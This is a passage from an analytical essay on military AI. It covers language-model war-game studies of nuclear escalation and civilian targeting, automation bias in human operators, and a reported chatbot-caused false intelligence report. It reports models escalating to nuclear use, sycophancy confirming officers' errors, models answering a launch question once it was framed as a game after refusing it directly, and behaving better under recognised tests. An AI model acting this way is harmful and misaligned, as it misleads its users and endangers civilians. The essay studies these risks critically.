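Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, while King's College London gives the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes. The escalation scale may explain the difference. Payne counts any action rated 450 or higher as nuclear use. A limited strike on a military target is rated 450, but a threat to destroy cities is rated 850, so a game could be counted even if no one fired a nuclear weapon.

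GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini recorded that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out. On the last turn Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned these strikes into full nuclear war.

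Payne finds the refusal to concede puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules may explain much of it. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a player who made concessions could expect to lose. A threat against cities earned its full territorial value only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon. The briefings also discouraged concessions. One told the player that allies would defect at any sign of weakness, and another that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

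The deadline result has a similar weakness. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a time limit. The games with deadlines used different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government, so the rest of the briefing may have mattered more than the deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline explains the result.

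*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with single questions instead of a full game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. The researchers put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could decline to escalate, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models threatened nuclear force far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of crisis answers depending on the model.

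The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because one counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

Length alone could thus cause a rare choice to occur in nearly half the games. The rules and briefings could plausibly explain much of the rest.

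A third study shows how far the set-up can move a model. In Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a model advises a country called Alpha on the last move of a game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none. Launching wins at once, with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions never mention civilians. Touchent tested nine models, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

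| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Answer one question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Play up to 40 turns without a deadline | 1 game in 6 |
| Play against a deadline of 12 to 20 turns | 8 games in 8 |
| Make one final move against a country that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

(The two middle rows use Payne's count, with the city threats included.) Each figure applies to a particular task, and none is the model's true rate of recommending nuclear war. Someone who read only one of the studies would get a badly mistaken idea of the model.

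### Civilian targets

Most military advice concerns smaller decisions, such as which building to hit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's game to study them. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five kinds of civilian target, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

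LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The region made little difference. Deliberately attacking a civilian object breaks the principle of distinction, the law-of-war rule that forces may direct attacks only at military objectives. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a harm value, based on the deaths in three comparable real attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that chose acceptable targets early in a session might not continue to do so.

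Each simulation involves 252 choices, because six countries choose three actions on each of 14 turns. A player picking at random would average 42 strikes on civilian targets, whereas LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.5 and Gemini-2.5 fewer than one. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for anyone to carry out their choices unchecked. Drinkall concedes that the list of options, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human players for comparison. A real planning tool should not offer a refugee camp as a target, but it might do so if the camp were mislabelled.

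### Wording, instructions and roles

Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's decisions. When Alpha was already winning in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often included the human toll, which was not in the prompt.

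The rise from 40 to 93 percent is the most worrying result here. It came from adding an instruction to think and write out the analysis in English, which most people would consider harmless or even prudent. The other languages made little difference to models that already launched almost every time. Wording seems to matter most when a model's decision is close, which is also when an officer is most likely to want advice.

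Telling a model to avoid escalation, alongside other priorities, can also make it more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 then fired on the Chinese boats more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire until fired upon. The models may have been following the instructions faithfully, since shooting first is one way to protect a crew.

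Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about instructions. They reran the calm version of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut it by up to 48 percent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

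Their experiment shows that a user can make a model milder, but a milder model is not necessarily a better adviser. They acknowledge that the score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims. A model that gave in to every demand would therefore have scored very well.

Assigned roles have a stronger effect in recent work than the pacifist and sociopath roles did in 2024, although the tests differ. When Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical crises, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The difference could reflect prejudice or knowledge of how these governments behave. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had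 less effect, raising the rate of nuclear threats or use by at most eight percentage points.

The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of their crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for a little of this variation. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

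### Are games good evidence?

Players risk nothing in a war game, which is a serious problem with human players because they may order a strike that they would never order with their own families in range. It matters less with a language model, which has no family or city to lose in a real crisis either. The model receives both the game and the crisis as text, so it is more useful to ask how similar the two texts are.

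War games may differ a good deal from real decisions, and a model may respond to the difference. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to say whether to launch when asked directly, but answered once the same decision became a move in an academic game. A game can thus bring out behaviour that a plain request would not. A test can also hide behaviour, if a model recognises that its safety is being tested and behaves better than it would at work. Military use doesn't divide neatly into games and real decisions, because staffs spend much of their time on exercises, and a request about a real crisis may look just like part of an exercise.

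The scenario designers choose can also affect how much the models escalate. In September 2026, War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, described a border-crisis game in which the AI players at first avoided war, so the designers raised the stakes. This is reasonable if the aim is to study fighting, but if other designers do the same, published games will contain more escalation than the models would show during ordinary tensions.

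Human players are an imperfect standard for comparison because, according to the same article, games give people a strong bias toward action. By one measure, Lamparth's human teams were quite aggressive, and the models look somewhat more so. Among human teams that began with de-escalation, 65 percent turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

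Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares a game with real history. The fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game under the same rules, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the actions of eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland with what states did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Using real governments avoids the oddities of human players, but the record contains no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers and can't show how close any of those governments came to it.

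Some newer games do include people, but not all of them allow a comparison with AI. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), human players representing NATO members faced a Russia run by AI, which kept up effective pressure on them. The game tested AI as an opponent and had no human-run Russia for comparison. The institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) came closer to a direct comparison. A human security council and an AI one faced the same Taiwan crisis, while a human team playing China responded to each separately. But there was only one council of each kind, so it's hard to tell whether differences between them reflect how people and machines behave in general or just how these two groups behaved.

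According to an April 2026 critique in *War on the Rocks*, games between models reveal little about nuclear wars that humans would control. This is a sound objection to using the games to forecast wars, but it matters less when they are used to study what a model might recommend as an adviser. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), adding that models already shape the discussions of human strategists.

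The last objection is that developers replace models faster than researchers can test them. The models Lamparth and colleagues used are now mainly of historical interest, and the leading developers have already released successors to those in the 2026 studies. It would be foolish to choose a product today because its predecessor did well in one of these games. But dependence on wording appears in both Lamparth's results with GPT-3.5 and Touchent's with models released years later, so there is good reason to expect it in the next generation until someone shows otherwise.

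### What a staff can learn from the results

Suppose a planning officer asks a model how to respond to a blockade, and it recommends a nuclear threat. The experiments don't show whether this is good advice, but they do suggest asking again several times, with the options reordered and the countries' names swapped. If the recommendation changes, the model has no settled answer, and the officer should give its first one little weight. The officer still has to judge the argument if the recommendation stays the same, because that shows only that the model is consistent.

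The list of options also needs checking. Jensen and colleagues' original arms-control questions allowed only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers let the models reject every option, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. A staff that asks a model to choose among three courses of action may likewise get a firm recommendation for one that the model would have changed if allowed.

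Whoever writes a military system's standing instructions shapes its advice, perhaps more than the officer who types the question. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models they tested. A headquarters would therefore learn more from testing its own system than from any published escalation rate. It could run the system on its past exercises and have experienced officers answer the same questions without seeing the system's replies.

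## When people trust machine advice too much or too little

A person can follow or reject a machine's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. Each of the four outcomes has a military example.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use (carrier pilots during a catapult launch) | Algorithm aversion (USS Vincennes, 1988) |
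| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias (Patriot missile crews, 2003) | Correct rejection (Stanislav Petrov, 1983) |

Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch, and he correctly judged that the alarm was false. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop have someone like him in mind. Carrier pilots who leave the launch to a computer are an equally good example of sound judgment. During a catapult launch, an F/A-18's flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot can. The US Navy therefore instructs its pilots to keep their hands off the stick and monitor the launch, as Perry World House describes.

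It can be reasonable to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and the user cannot tell when it is wrong, it makes sense to follow it every time and accept an occasional error. Automation bias occurs when the user follows wrong advice despite having good reason to doubt it, or without making an easy check.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a water tanker that the software labelled a launcher. An error of omission means failing to act because the software raised no alert. If the software leaves a real launcher unmarked, an analyst who no longer scans the whole picture will miss it too.

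Omission is harder to study afterwards, because nobody keeps a record of alerts that never appeared. It can affect plans as well as targets. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes AI-enabled workflows that determine which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives.

### Patriot and Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment needed for a wider view of the air traffic. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that they had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Ten days later, Patriot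 missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had reported as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

Patriot batteries also shot down real Iraqi missiles in that war, so their crews had some grounds for trust. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights passing so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

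Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

The US Navy's investigation makes this case a less clear example of algorithm aversion than the table suggests. Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code. But it presented these facts as separate readings, and the large displays did not show altitude. Nobody aboard received a plain message that the aircraft was an airliner, and the crew misread or misreported the correct data they had.

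Telling crews to trust their systems less would have been bad advice aboard Vincennes, though it might seem right to someone who knew only about the Patriot losses. The Patriot and Vincennes crews all had very little time, expected an attack, and fired at something that posed no threat to them. People in that position may accept any information that fits the danger they fear, whether it comes from a computer or a colleague.

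### The West Point experiment

Disasters show that both errors happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the days when crews handled the advice well. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure the rates by testing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

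The participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the image obscured. After each answer, they usually received advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and in about one case in nine they received none.

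Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where the image showed enough for participants to check the advice. Participants who followed wrong advice on these aircraft gave up a correct answer they could have verified.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice on the easier aircraft | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
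| Adjusted estimate, counting only trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of figures for automation bias describe the same errors. Roughly half of the 516 cadet trials involved wrong advice, so the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials, or close to 8 percent. The adjusted estimates also account for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, trust in AI and knowledge of it, so they are the better guide to how often people follow a machine when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five.

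The 44 and 45 percent that Kahn and colleagues report as algorithm aversion are misleading because they appear to include people who already agreed with the advice. The researchers counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch answers, but a cadet who had correctly answered "enemy" had no reason to switch when the AI gave the same answer. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, one would expect about 524 trials with advice in total, so the 516 reported can't be only those in which the cadet and the AI disagreed.

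Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people kept a wrong answer when the advice was right. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials and they did not switch in 229 of those, they switched to the right answer about 29 times. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. If their first answers here were equally good, about 59 of the 258 trials began with a wrong answer, and the cadets kept it in about half of these. The same arithmetic suggests that the civilians, who got 52 percent right in practice, kept a wrong answer about 80 percent of the time.

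On the same assumptions, cadets who started with a right answer gave it up for wrong advice about 10 percent of the time, and civilians about 35 percent. These estimates are crude, because accuracy may have changed after practice and the split between right and wrong advice was only roughly even. But they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The paper's conclusion that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice still holds after the correction.

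The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent for one still in testing), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the source was an AI or a person hardly mattered to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond to the right kind of information. In this experiment, however, the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was, because the researchers set accuracy at random for both kinds of source. Cadets who relied more on the "extensively tested" source were simply trusting an on-screen description, and an officer who believes a vendor's brochure could be making the same mistake.

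### Why the cadets did better, and what the test left out

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but concede that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt it. After they adjusted for other differences between the groups, being at West Point predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, but knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds did not. The cause could be the academy's training in making decisions, the kind of person it admits, or that cadets took an aircraft-recognition task more seriously.

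The three-year interval between the surveys is also a problem. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2025 many young civilians had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but deciding whether to believe an AI might depend on it. The groups also differed in nationality, and only 45 percent of the cadets invited took part. Cadets have not yet worked with these systems in a headquarters, so the results may not apply to an experienced sergeant or a colonel. Because every participant answered before receiving advice, the experiment could detect only errors of commission.

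The advice was also unusual because it was right only about half the time. A military would not knowingly field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A user who has checked a hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next check to be worth the effort.

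Users with more automation bias can still make fewer mistakes if their system is more accurate. In a hypothetical example, one system is right 80 times in 100, and its users catch 14 of the 20 errors. Another is right 99 times in 100, and its users catch nothing. The second group follows all the wrong advice but makes only one mistake per hundred cases, while the first group makes six. A military should therefore measure how many errors remain after human review, as well as how often people follow bad advice. The second system would become much more dangerous if an enemy learned how to trigger its errors.

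The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the strongest background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

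If the pattern also holds as a person learns, a short introductory course could turn a mildly suspicious officer into an overconfident one. The study does not show this, because it compared different people at one time. It also included few experts. According to Kahn and colleagues, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its questions about AI correctly.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

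*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes instead that people will defer to it.

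*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

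Preferring human sources is sensible if the software is less reliable than an intelligence officer, but it could lead to deaths if the software is more reliable. The West Point design made it easier to judge whether such a preference was a mistake, because the researchers knew which answers were right.

The Israeli result also contrasts with reports from the war in Gaza. Keating cites *+972 Magazine*, which reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system designed to identify Hamas targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. But the experiment and the reports could both be accurate, because people who are cautious in a survey may behave differently when they have a long queue of targets and a commander waiting.

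In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed each of 81 trainees 12 short film clips. The trainees controlled an imaginary remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and they had to decide whether to shoot a stranger. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, some right and some wrong, and other clips had no labels.

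In one of the two sets of clips, the object the stranger was holding affected the trainees' accuracy far more than the labels did. The published estimates imply that, with the sharper footage in that set, the trainees chose correctly about nine times in ten when the object was a rifle but only about three times in ten when it was a camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but they had no measurable effect. The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that some could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

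More senior officers also have reservations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy and rated their trust in nine AI technologies, whose accuracy, degree of human control, effects and regulation varied at random. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths made the biggest difference, with the highest death toll lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest.

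The officers' answers depended more on the harm a technology did than on its precision. This is rational, because a commander should demand more certainty when a mistake would kill more people. But it means "trust" in such a survey measures approval of the results as well as confidence that the machine is right.

Officers who say they distrust machine advice may still follow it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they do not trust. An officer might tell a researcher that machines need close supervision, then return to a job where the approved procedure is to accept the machine's recommendations.

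### What fluent language models add

The West Point cadets received one-word advice about an aircraft they could see, whereas a language model can give an analyst a page of conclusions about events nobody present has seen. To check the page, the analyst has to find and read the reports behind each claim, and consider whether the model left out any that contradict it. That could take longer than writing the page without the model. Because the model saves the most time when nobody checks its work, people in a busy office will be tempted not to.

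The writing can also hide where the information came from. Jacquelyn Schneider directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was a US Air Force intelligence officer early in her career. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and gives "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

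Readers could once treat good presentation as some sign of careful work. An analyst who organised the evidence, used the correct headings and stated a level of confidence had probably spent hours on the subject, although the conclusion could still be wrong. A language model can produce the same headings and cautious phrases in seconds, whether or not the evidence supports them. Presentation is now a much weaker sign of the work behind a report, but readers may take years to stop relying on it.

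Models can also be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that in 2026 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, called sycophancy a "severe threat" to the armed forces. The newspaper warned that models could endorse a user's errors, ignore alternatives and confirm choices a commander had already made. This warning is better evidence of what the Chinese military worries about than of how often sycophancy occurs in a headquarters.

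People tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so training AI models on human ratings can reward agreement as well as accuracy. In 2023 Anthropic researchers found that five leading AI assistants often changed correct answers when a user challenged them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because it had made the model too flattering.

A sycophantic model's agreement is worth less as evidence. Suppose an officer thinks there is an even chance that an enemy convoy is preparing to attack, and asks a model whether it agrees. One model says yes in 90 percent of cases when an attack is coming and in 30 percent when it is not. Another is more eager to please, and says yes in 95 and 80 percent of cases. (Again, the numbers are invented.) After a yes from each model, the officer should believe in the attack with a probability of

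$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.30}=0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80}\approx 0.54$$

The eager model's answer gives the officer almost no information. But it may be just as well written, and an officer who doesn't know about the bias will probably become just as confident.

An officer may start with a mistaken opinion and have the model return it with supporting arguments. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which a person gives up a sound opinion for a machine's bad one. Even an officer who distrusts machines can accept the model's answer in this case, because people seldom look for faults in an answer they already believe. Asking the model for the most likely explanation, without first mentioning an attack, would at least avoid revealing the answer the officer expects.

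### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Four people familiar with the episode described it to CNN, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

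An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion in the military's format for intelligence reports. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

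Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That probably describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without adequate checks. It less clearly describes the people who launched the aircraft. They had what looked like a conventional intelligence report and may not have known that AI had played any part in it. If they didn't know, they believed they were relying on a colleague. Teaching them to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report showed where AI had been used.

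The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. When an answer appears in a chat window, readers can see that it came from a chatbot. The standard format removed that warning and probably helped the claim pass from office to office.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. The public account doesn't make clear how the chatbot reached its conclusion or what the analyst asked it. The chatbot might have invented a detail, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or drawn a bad inference from accurate intercepts. If the analyst's question already mentioned nuclear components, sycophancy could have contributed, but there is no public evidence that it did.

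Keating adds that the report does not explain exactly how officials found the error. How they found it matters a great deal for judging the risk. If a routine review caught it, the military's checks worked, although alarmingly late. If someone found it only because they happened to be curious, other false reports may have gone unnoticed.

People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea while the two governments argued, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia then found no such chemicals. The dispute caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. This makes it hard to judge how close the 2026 incident came to war, though an armed boarding during a conflict with Iran would have been more dangerous than the port inspection that China agreed to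 in 1993.

CNN also found that different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. One office might check a claim about a ship's cargo against the manifest before passing it on, while another accepts the same claim because the report looks normal.

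## What speed and volume leave for human review

Before computer vision, armed forces collected far more pictures than anyone could look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Software now searches the images first, but people check the results at about the same speed as before, so the bottleneck has moved from finding possible targets to checking them.

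The time available also determines what a reviewer can check. In one minute, an analyst can see whether a picture plausibly shows a launcher. In two hours, the same analyst can compare older images, find out who uses the building next door and look for reports that contradict the label.

### How many reviewers a target list needs

A staff can keep up only if

$$\text{reviewers} > \text{targets arriving per hour} \times \text{hours per review}$$

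In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that each target took one person two hours to review. At least 84 people would have to be reviewing at all times, which would require 168 people working 12-hour shifts. With only 20 reviewers on duty at any time, there would be 480 working hours in the day, or less than 29 minutes per target.

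A staff that only just meets the condition will still fall behind, because targets do not arrive evenly. If 100 arrive in one hour, 84 reviewers will finish 42 and leave 58 waiting. After that, they can reduce the backlog by only one target every three hours, so clearing it takes about a week. A staff of 100 would clear its backlog in six hours.

When targets arrive too fast to review fully, a commander can delay some, drop some, find more reviewers or shorten the reviews. A mobile launcher may drive away during a delay, and trained reviewers are scarce during a war. Shortening the reviews is the easiest choice and the hardest to notice later, because an approval looks the same in the records whether it took two hours or two minutes.

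Reviewing targets before a war reduces the work left once it begins. If reviewers had already examined 800 of the 1,000 targets and needed 15 minutes to recheck each one, while the other 200 needed the full two hours, the work would take 600 hours and require 25 people on duty instead of 84. Skipping the recheck would save more time, but reviewers would then miss any change since the first review, such as the one that apparently occurred at the school in Minab.

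The condition also applies separately to each kind of specialist. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, estimated the load on Israel's military lawyers at the start of the Gaza war. The Israeli military said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten targeting lawyers were on duty at any one time, which would have left less than 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target. He found it implausible that they could have reviewed the targets diligently at that pace.

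Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that not every target file needs a lawyer. He considered legal review of every file good practice where feasible, but he had aimed to train commanders well enough to bring him the doubtful cases. Many of the early targets also came from a bank that Israel had built up over years, and an officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the bank. Elliott acknowledges this but argues that even a validated target needs a fresh estimate of the harm to civilians. Elliott's calculation therefore shows only that the lawyers had little time for rechecking, not that they skipped their work.

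### Maven's savings and the strikes on Iran

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that, in exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held to develop Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known figure for how much staff Maven saves. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

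The comparison is about efficiency. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so they were a poor test of whether 20 people would notice a family living beside a real target. Much of the reduction in staff presumably came from eliminating work that nobody would miss, such as moving data between systems by hand. But a staff of 2,000 is also more likely to include someone who knows that a building has changed hands.

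Army leaders hoped to have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people had to make them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Spreading the work over many units would allow more time per decision but save fewer staff.

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace then slowed, and Central Command (CENTCOM) counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave about 6,000 after 13 days, more than 11,000 on 28 March and more than 13,000 on 6 April. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a *Newsweek* analysis, puts the 13,000 at the one-month mark, about a week too early.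 The table shows approximate daily rates calculated from these rounded totals, again assuming two hours per review.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Reviewers needed on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Day 2 | 250 | 250 | 21 |
| Days 3–13 | 4,750 | 432 | 36 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 313 | 27 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 | 19 |

The first day is probably the least representative, though it gets most of the attention. Planners also had the most time to prepare for it. From the second day on, a large headquarters could have spent two hours on each target.

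Targets that appear without warning can leave little time for review. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 had emerged in real time and that US forces had "immediately addressed" them, according to Free Press Journal's *US hits over 13000 targets, 13 American troops killed in Iran war*. Spread over 38 days, these come to about 105 a day, so nine reviewers on duty could in theory give each one two hours. But if a launcher will be gone in ten minutes, reviewers have at most ten minutes to check it. Several people can divide the checks among themselves, but adding people doesn't shorten some checks, such as waiting to see who comes out of a building.

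### Watching a machine that is usually right

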